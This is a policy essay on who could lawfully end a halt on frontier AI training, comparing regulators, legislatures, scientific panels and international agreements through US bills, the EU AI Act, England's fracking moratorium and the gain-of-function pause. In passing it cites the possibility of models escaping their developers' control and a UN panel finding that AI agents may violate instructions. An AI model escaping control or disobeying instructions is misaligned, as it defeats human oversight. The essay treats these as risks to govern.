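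The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) and the progressive Center for American Progress both think the US government already licenses the release of finished models in practice. Cato calls the current voluntary testing "a licensing system in disguise", in which a company that refuses can expect retaliation through export controls or designation as a supply-chain risk. It considers this worse than formal licensing because a company can hardly dispute an informal decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to override the restriction.

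The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, creates no such process. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility, according to the Associated Press. No court could enforce these promises. If an auditor told a company's directors that its safeguards were too weak to resume development, the directors could resume anyway.

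Gizmodo reported that in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of what he calls a Super Intelligence Force. A president can have such an office coordinate agencies and speak for him, but he cannot give it any authority over private companies that Congress has not given him. Clayton could have a lot of influence over when an informal halt is relaxed, but a company that disagreed with him would have no procedure for challenging him.

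### States, Britain and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither law lets officials stop a training run. Illinois's AI statute, also in force since January 2026, governs employers' use of AI in decisions such as hiring and does not cover the training of models.

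If the reports are candid, they could still help whoever decides on a restart. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they will be. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its own safety policy, and he thinks any developer could game a required risk report.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then add their own powers, which would make lifting a halt more complicated. A company halted by both the federal government and California would need both to agree before it resumed training, and a federal finding that training was safe would not bind California. Requiring two approvals reduces the risk of lifting a halt too early but raises the risk of keeping it too long. A company could also escape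 California's order by moving the training run to a data centre in Nevada, unless the state's law covered work directed from California.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable testing body that examines frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to stop them, and the government's September 2026 AI update listed no frontier AI bill.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service offered to the public. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. China's position resembles Europe's on paper, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to defy a government instruction to stop, whatever its legal basis, and outsiders might never learn who had issued or withdrawn it.

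| Power | Can it order a halt? | Does it reach training? | Who lifts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It can take a model off the European market | Not before a model's release; doubtful afterwards | The Commission |
| Defense Production Act | In theory, by redirecting chips or work | Yes, but no president has tried | The president or the agency that issued the order |
| US export controls | They can bar exports and foreigners' access | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | The Commerce Department |
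| US emergency economic powers | They can block dealings with a foreign interest | Only where foreigners have a stake | The president, or the emergency lapses after a year |
| White House Accord | No | No | Nobody, since there is no order to lift |
| California and New York | No, only reports and penalties | Reports cover some internal risks | Nobody, since there is no order to lift |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Nobody, since there is no order to lift |
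| China's generative AI rules | They can suspend public services | Not if the developer offers no public service | The regulator that suspended the service |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | The agency, by a process that Congress would define |

Giving a national regulator control over a restart would therefore require new legislation, at least in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the government could constrain dangerous AI research, also argues that the authority must come from Congress, and that a flexible agency must also act quickly.

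### Expertise

Part of the expertise problem is hiring, because AI companies pay the specialists a regulator needs far more than governments usually can. One section of the Defense Production Act lets agency heads hire outside the normal civil service at higher pay, and Amodei's licensed testers would let an agency buy expertise it could not hire. Both approaches draw on a small group of specialists who know the companies well, which helps the regulator assess the evidence but also makes capture more likely.

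Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody, in government or elsewhere, knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future. They say case-by-case review would therefore leave companies working as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the regulator could do harm even with well-paid, excellent staff, because the public would take an approval to mean more than it did.

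The objection that the science is inadequate applies equally to developers, who would be using the same science to certify themselves. It is a reason not to lift a halt on the basis of such tests at all. A body that considers lifting a halt by mistake much worse than keeping one by mistake needs strong evidence that the danger is small, and if no available test can provide it, the body should keep refusing. The disagreement with Amodei is about how informative the tests are. An agency could make some progress on that question by publishing, before it receives any application, which results would persuade it to lift a halt. It would also be useful to know if its own experts could not name any.

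### Delay

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thinks an approval agency would be disastrously slow. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August 2026 he compared a proposed federal testing body for new models to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that models would be held up waiting for tests while China won, and said that the FDA and the aviation regulator take years to approve new products.

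Regulatory reviews can be slow, but reviewing a restart should take less time than reviewing a new product. The agency would already know the company and the reason for the halt, and only a handful of developers could ever apply. The FDA's 30-day limit on answering a company under clinical hold shows that a regulator can work to a tight timetable when the issues are already documented. A halt on the whole industry would be harder to lift, since every developer might apply in the same week, and whoever got the first answer would gain a head start worth a great deal of money. The agency could avoid choosing a winner by announcing its decisions on the same day, though everybody would then wait for the slowest case.

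A deadline also needs a rule for when the agency misses it. Trump's executive order on AI provides for government reviews of new models lasting "up to thirty days", but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says nobody has defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. The article proposes a maximum period, after which the company may release the model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June, would also let a developer go ahead if the evaluator ran late, and would give the evaluator no power to block release.

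Ending a training halt automatically when the regulator misses a deadline is risky. An understaffed agency would end halts by falling behind, and a developer could slow it down by sending it too many documents. The FDA's approach is safer because a clinical hold stays in force when the agency answers late. This puts the burden of the delay on the company, so a fair statute would fund the agency properly and let the company ask a court to order a decision, but would not let the court treat the delay as approval.

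### Reach

A national regulator can lift only its own halt. After two crashes, aviation authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. The American regulator allowed it to fly again in November 2020 and the European one in January 2021, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. These separate decisions worked tolerably well because each country could keep the aircraft out of its own skies. A country can't protect itself in the same way from a model that escapes its developer's control abroad, so if the United States lifted a halt too early, Europe's refusal to lift its own would not help much.

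Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so an American halt would stop much of the frontier at once, whereas a British one would stop very little. But Chinese developers would carry on, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI must therefore include a policy on China. It says the two main proposals are to hold back Chinese development, for instance through chip controls, and to make a deal with China. Amodei's September essay contains a version of each.

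An AI safety agency would have to decide whether to end a halt while the American lead was shrinking, and its statute would have to say whether it could take that into account. If the agency could consider foreign rivals, a strong new Chinese model might become a reason to resume training that its own experts thought unsafe. If the statute ruled this out, the agency might keep a halt in place on sound technical grounds while the country lost a lead that its elected leaders cared about more, and those leaders would want a way to overrule it.

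## A legislature or head of government decides

Elected leaders who can overrule a regulator already have the final say over a halt. Some people think these leaders should make the decision openly themselves.

The case for letting a legislature or head of government decide is that ending a halt means accepting a risk on everyone's behalf, and expertise in AI doesn't give anyone a better right to make that choice. The gains and losses also fall on different people. A developer's shareholders profit from a restart, while a truck driver may lose his job to the resulting model and would be in as much danger as anyone else if it escaped. Democracies usually settle such conflicts by voting, and voters can remove a politician who chose badly but not OpenAI's board.

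Senator Sanders made a version of this argument when he announced his bill. He wants "the American people and people throughout the world" to decide the future, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, though only Americans elect Congress. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, likewise made strong public support a condition for lifting a ban.

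But legislators can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave each case to an agency. In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk, and the FDA applied the rule. The democratic argument therefore supports elected control over the standard more clearly than it supports a vote on each restart. This is harder to do for AI, because a laboratory can test whether an additive causes cancer in rats, but nobody can yet measure the chance that a training run will end in disaster. If Congress wrote a risk limit into law, the agency's estimate would decide most cases and hide much of the political choice.

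### Three ways to control the exit

The simplest tool is a statute that only another statute can end. Senator Sanders introduced a bill of this kind in March 2026. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). If Congress passed a weak law, opponents could argue that it didn't meet this condition and that construction was still illegal. A Congress that wanted to end the moratorium could avoid that dispute by saying so in the new law, because the condition doesn't bind later Congresses.

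A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but it doesn't guarantee a vote on renewal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, as an amendment to a bill that senators then rejected. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September. A halt on AI training could end the same way if it had a sunset clause. Legislators who want a vote without that risk could schedule one on ending the halt, and let the halt continue unless the vote passes.

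A sunset clause also has to make clear what expires. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid companies to release advanced systems unless they take part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the sunset clause does not mention the ban on release. Companies could then be required to join a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the ban as expired too, but the drafters could have made this clear in a few words.

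The third tool is to let a minister or agency end the halt while legislators keep a veto. In Britain, some regulations take effect only after both Houses of Parliament approve them, as they did with the mitochondrial donation regulations in 2015. American law makes this harder. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress could not cancel an executive decision, because a legislative act must pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress can still disapprove an agency's rule, but the president can veto the disapproval. Trump vetoed a similar resolution in 2019, after both chambers voted to end the national emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and the House fell short of the two thirds needed to override him.

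A congressional veto would therefore do little to stop a president who wanted to lift a halt. A rule that nothing is lifted until Congress approves would be much stronger. Hawley's bill uses that method for its definition of an advanced system, which starts at 10^26 training operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would need congressional approval, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The same safeguard would matter a great deal in a law that halted training, because raising a compute threshold tenfold would free every developer working below the new line, and an official could describe the change as a technical update.

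### What "permanent" means in the Sanders and Casar bill

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded that threshold, so the pause would extend well beyond today's leading models. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from it. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

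Congress would not vote again before the pause ended. The department would write the rules that end the pause, and the president would choose its head, although Sanders argues for the bill on the grounds that the public must decide. Congress would have a say through the Senate's vote on that nominee and through the budget. This may be a sensible division of work, but it gives the president more control over the restart than the sponsors' speeches suggest.

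The permanent ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains and any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that undoing the ban would take a new act of Congress, though this is true of nearly every federal statute.

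A "permanent" ban could be repealed, but it would never lapse on its own, and no official could lift it by finding that superintelligence had become safe. Repeal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the ban in place for decades. Even a constitutional amendment would not make the ban irreversible. The United States added the prohibition of alcohol to its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

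A later government could also weaken the ban without repealing it. One way is to reinterpret the definition of a banned system, which the sponsors changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By September 23 a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release. A department that interpreted "most domains" in developers' favor could allow much more development before the ban applied. Congress could also withhold the money for enforcement. Since 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, although marijuana remained illegal under federal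 law.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. The sponsors had said that the bill should be a top priority if that happened, and Casar renewed his call for a ban on November 30. But Democratic control does not guarantee the bill a majority. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing their own comprehensive AI legislation, and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Landes doubts that every Democrat would support 20-year prison sentences. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

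The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If he vetoed a halt and every member voted, supporters would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him. A statutory halt before his term ends in January 2029 therefore depends on Trump changing his mind or on many Republicans voting to override him. If a later president signed a halt and wanted to keep it, Congress would need the same two-thirds majorities to repeal it over her veto.

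### What voters say

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

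People who want AI to slow down may not want a halt. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken on September 16–18, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together. A halt limited to frontier training might still be popular because it would leave existing products alone, but these results don't show that.

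There is less evidence on ending a halt. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept a restart with people who never would, and it doesn't show whose proof the first group would believe.

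Voters don't agree on who should be in charge either. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The 61 percent who chose some elected part of government help the case for democratic control, but the president had the least support of the four. The poll predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have reduced support for the industry.

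### Fracking in England

England has already had a halt on fracking that ministers could end once they judged the evidence sufficient. Fracking, which pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas, can cause small earthquakes. In August 2019, a magnitude 2.9 tremor shook homes near a site in Lancashire. That November, the government stopped consenting to fracking in England until it had "compelling new evidence" about predicting and managing such tremors. Ministers set this test as policy, and it was not written into any statute.

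By spring 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed gas prices up further, and ministers asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced. The Survey reported that forecasting these earthquakes and their size was still a scientific challenge and that significant gaps in knowledge remained. Liz Truss's government published the report on September 22 and lifted the moratorium the same day.

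Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, defended lifting England's fracking moratorium in 2022 by arguing that the need for secure energy justified tolerating more risk and disturbance. He also argued that companies had fracked only three test wells in Britain, so more drilling was the only way to get the missing data.

The first reason was a political judgement of the kind that elected ministers are supposed to make. But the government had told the public that its decision would depend on evidence, and the evidence had barely changed. The 2019 Conservative manifesto had promised not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely". The second reason is serious because a halt can prevent the research that would justify ending it. Nobody can fully know how a larger training run will behave without doing it. But this is an argument for allowing a few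 closely watched test wells, or small training runs like those OpenAI used in August, while the general halt continues.

Parliament did not do much better. On October 19 the Labour opposition proposed setting aside time for a bill to ban fracking. Government whips had told Conservative MPs to treat the vote as a test of confidence in Truss, but a minister cast doubt on that just before they voted. The government won by 326 to 230, but many of its MPs were deciding whether to bring down a prime minister rather than judging the earthquake risk from fracking. Truss announced her resignation the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium a week later, citing the manifesto.

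Ministers had lifted a halt and reimposed it within five weeks without significant new geological evidence. The test still had some value, because anyone could see from the Survey's published report that ministers had not met it. But a promise to voters did more to bring the moratorium back. No company fracked a well in those five weeks, partly because each still needed consent for its site. An AI company, by contrast, could restart training within hours, and restoring the halt later would not erase what the model had learned.

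### Turnover, speed and expertise

A US president can quickly revoke a predecessor's executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A halt that rested on an executive order would be just as easy to end.

A statute offers more protection, but a president can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while he looked for a buyer. Apple and Google restored the app after the attorney general assured them they would not be liable. AI developers might be more cautious if their executives faced prison, because a later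 administration could still prosecute those executives.

Elections exist partly to allow changes of government, and a new majority should be able to end a halt it campaigned against. But lifting a halt by mistake can be harder to undo than keeping one by mistake, so a legislature could require a delay before a decision to lift takes effect, long enough for opponents to organise or for a court to hear a challenge. A decision to reimpose the halt could take effect immediately.

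Slowness is a problem mainly when ending a halt requires a statute. Congress kept the Delaney Clause in force for pesticide residues until 1996, long after better instruments had begun to detect traces too small to matter much. Congress can move faster in an emergency. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within about two weeks of the Treasury's request. But patients waiting for an undiscovered cure don't create that kind of emergency, so a statutory halt might well last longer than the reasons for it.

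Legislators also have few people who could check a developer's evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Hawley's bill would partly fill the gap by having the Energy Department test models and send Congress a plan for overseeing AI, updated every year. But the department's head serves the president, so in a dispute over a restart, Congress could be relying on evidence from the official whose decision it was supposed to check.

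## A scientific panel decides

Legislators who cannot check a developer's evidence could delegate the decision to people who can. Whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control is partly a question of fact, and the result of an election or a board vote is not evidence about it. A university researcher who serves on a panel for a few years does not have to protect a share price or please voters. A panel can also include members from many countries, so US and Chinese officials might both accept its findings even though neither would trust the other's regulator.

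### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The best-known version of this idea is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories included the influential AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The full text, given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

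The Statement names nobody to certify either condition. "Broad" could mean 60 percent of scientists or 95 percent, and the scientists could be those who build models, those who study the dangers, or everyone with a relevant doctorate. Public buy-in is somewhat easier to certify, through a legislative vote or a referendum, but either would cover only one country. An open letter can leave these details out, and probably has to in order to attract tens of thousands of signatures. A law or treaty that copied the Statement's wording would start a dispute over who was entitled to announce the consensus.

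Under this wording, scientists must also predict how developers will behave. A researcher might believe a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. She could not honestly join a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", even though her doubt is about management rather than AI.

### How far experts disagree

AI researchers do not currently agree on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

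The answers also depended on the wording. The research group AI Impacts asked some survey respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Whoever drafts a panel's question could therefore change the panel's answer without meaning to.

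More discussion may not settle the matter. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Both studies predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

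### Choosing the members and the threshold

When experts disagree this much, the rules for choosing a panel can determine its conclusion. Suppose an official picks nine people at random from a large pool of qualified candidates to decide whether training can safely resume, and each votes for the view they already hold. In one pool, perhaps of researchers who build models, 60 percent think resuming is safe. In another, perhaps of researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, 40 percent do. The table gives the chance that a panel drawn from each pool lifts the halt.

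| Votes needed to lift the halt | Pool where 60 percent think it safe | Pool where 40 percent think it safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 73 percent | 27 percent |
| 7 of 9 | 23 percent | 3 percent |
| 9 of 9 | 1 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |

The evidence is the same in every cell of the table. The default rule matters just as much. If the panel needed seven votes to extend the halt, instead of seven to lift it, a panel from the first pool would let the halt end 97 percent of the time. Real panel members would argue, some would change their minds, and nobody would pick them at random. An official who knew the candidates' views could choose a panel much more likely than a random one to give the answer he wanted.

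### Two questions for an expert council

The question a panel must answer also matters. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, and considers what should allow the parties to raise the cap. One option is to require approval from a council of experts, for which he describes two mandates.

Under the first approach, the council estimates the overall chance of catastrophe, for example the likelihood that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within 25 years. It then compares this with the likelihood if the agreement stays in place. The sensible rule would be to end the agreement once it no longer reduced the risk by much, although Finke's wording reverses the comparison.

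Finke gives two reasons why governments might resist this. A government and the council might weigh the dangers differently, with one most worried about mass unemployment and the other about AI systems that escape control. Governments as a group might also be more or less cautious than the council. In either case, they would have promised to accept a judgement they disagreed with on a matter they considered vital. He expects them to see this as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

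Under the second mandate, the governments choose specific technical problems and the council judges only whether somebody has solved them. Finke compares these with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. His candidates include proving mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, explaining a model's output completely in concepts people can understand, and building a capable model that skilled and well-paid attackers cannot trick into producing harmful output.

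The second mandate takes less away from governments, since they choose the problems, but it may be hard to say when a problem is solved. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a model, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council that had declared the problem solved after the first round would have had to reverse its decision after the second.

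Finke does not think solving any one of his candidate problems would be enough. Even if a council correctly found all of them solved, the real danger could come from something nobody had listed. Some of the problems may also be unsolvable. Finke notes that many people in the field treat provably safe AI as out of reach, and a halt that depended on it could last forever. He recommends that experts propose the conditions and governments accept them, partly because he thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce no clear majority.

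### The UN's scientific panel

The closest thing to a global council is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the Inquirer, the secretary-general chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the applications. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

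The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to two members of any one nationality and two from any one employer. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, therefore hold four of the 40 seats between them. The rules exclude employees of the UN but not employees of AI companies, who only have to disclose their conflicts of interest.

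The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to demand a developer's records, and the resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work. Excluding them would be a serious gap in a decision about a halt, since one of the main arguments for resuming is that a rival's army might get ahead.

The panel divided governments even though it has no power. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank were a potential conflict of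 interest. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish how they would handle differences of opinion. If the panel could end a halt, governments would have far more to gain from winning each of these disputes.

The scientists got along better than the diplomats. Ressa told reporters in July that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that members from every region had reached the same conclusions. This is encouraging, but they were agreeing on a summary of published research that did not oblige any government to act.

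She also described how the need for consensus among 40 people changes a text. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so what survived was "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. This process removes alarming claims that lack wide support, so a consensus report that doesn't mention a danger is no evidence that the danger is absent. It would remove reassuring claims in the same way. A panel that had to rule on a halt would have to say directly whether resuming was safe.

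In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI would probably have opposed ending a halt. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which evidence about a risk may arrive too late for governments to act on it. A halt eases this problem by giving researchers time to catch up, unless it also stops the experiments they need.

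When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. His reasoning applies even more strongly to a binding decision. Governments may trust the panel because its findings do not automatically trigger any action.

### The International AI Safety Report

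The other, older candidate is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned Bengio to chair after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The report concentrates on risks from frontier AI, so it is more relevant to a halt than the UN panel's work, which also covers languages, jobs and children's welfare.

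More than 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content. The team makes no policy recommendations, and the chair has ultimate responsibility. Under the UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should explain where and why experts disagree and may record dissenting views.

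Giving one person the final say is a good way to write a report, because it can be finished on time without 40 signatures. Ending a halt this way would leave the decision to one professor chosen by one government. The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers on the report. If both bodies said that training could resume, their agreement should count for much less than two independent opinions.

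Bengio also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and a developer could fairly ask whether he would judge its application with an open mind. But barring anyone who has taken a public position would exclude many of the best-informed people on both sides. Appointing people with known, opposing views may be more honest, as long as nobody expects them to be unanimous.

### The gain-of-function pause

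The United States has used scientific advisers to help end a halt on research. In October 2014 the White House and the health department stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research, the biologists' term for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Several accidents at government laboratories that year, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, had alarmed officials. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later let 10 of them continue.

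The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, for advice. Three months before the pause, the NIH had ended the terms of 11 of the board's 23 members and described this as routine turnover. To inform the new board, the NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute risk.

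Scientists who did estimate the risk of a pandemic disagreed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby put it at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent for each year that one laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, whose experiments with bird flu in ferrets had started the controversy, calculated from the safety measures at his own laboratory that an accident would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but he also knew his laboratory best.

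In May 2016 the board advised that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight, that a small part of it should get extra review before funding, and that some experiments should not be done at all. The pause stayed in place for another 19 months, through a change of president. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that December, when the health department adopted its own rules.

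Case-by-case review replaced the pause. A committee inside the health department examined risky proposals, and the funding agency then decided whether to fund them. In 2019 *Science* reported that the committee had approved two bird flu projects, one of them Fouchier's, without any public announcement. The department would not publish the reviews, and Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that outsiders could not judge the reasoning. The public had been able to follow the debate about lifting the pause, but not the funding decisions that came after it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

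### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Many people would have scientists estimate the risk and officials decide whether to accept it, as Washington did in 2014, and there is a good argument for this. Scher and colleagues report that Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 20 percent in 2023, and that Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 percent. Yet Bengio signed a call for a prohibition, while Amodei opposes even a pause. Their estimates can hardly explain the difference. They disagree about what the benefits are worth, whether a pause would work and who would gain from it, and expertise in computer science does not qualify anyone to settle those questions for other people.

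The division is less clean in practice, because scientists make value judgments while they estimate, such as which harms to count and how much evidence to demand before they call something safe. Officials, in turn, need someone's risk estimate to apply a limit. Suppose a law allowed training to resume if the risk of catastrophe was below 1 percent. The halt would continue if the panel were the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group, and end if it were the institute's sceptics. Whoever appointed the panel would therefore have decided whether the halt ended, even though parliament chose the acceptable risk.

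Officials can use a numerical limit to decide when to end a halt only if most competent experts' estimates fall on the same side of it. When they don't, a single agreed figure hides the most important disagreement. A law could require each panel member to publish an estimate and say what evidence would change it. An official who then lifted the halt would have to explain whose estimate she had relied on and why.

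## An international body decides

An official who ends a halt in one country also weakens it in every other. If the United States resumed frontier training while China stayed stopped, Chinese leaders would have to resume too or let American companies pull further ahead each month. American leaders would face the same choice if China resumed first. A halt that any leading country can leave whenever it likes therefore lasts only until one of them wants to leave. For it to last longer, countries have to share the power to lift it.

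A halt by the United States alone would soon use up its lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the two countries stopped together, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in only a couple of years unless the halt was enforced on them too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is likely necessary. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe both companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing together.

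Finke assumes, however, that signatories could not physically stop each other from defying the council's vote, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He also mentions a stronger arrangement proposed by other researchers, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. A restart would then need every signatory's cooperation in practice as well as in law, but nobody has built such a system.

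### A council of two

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has unusually detailed rules for changing a halt. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Council would appoint a Director-General to lead a technical body, which would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds.

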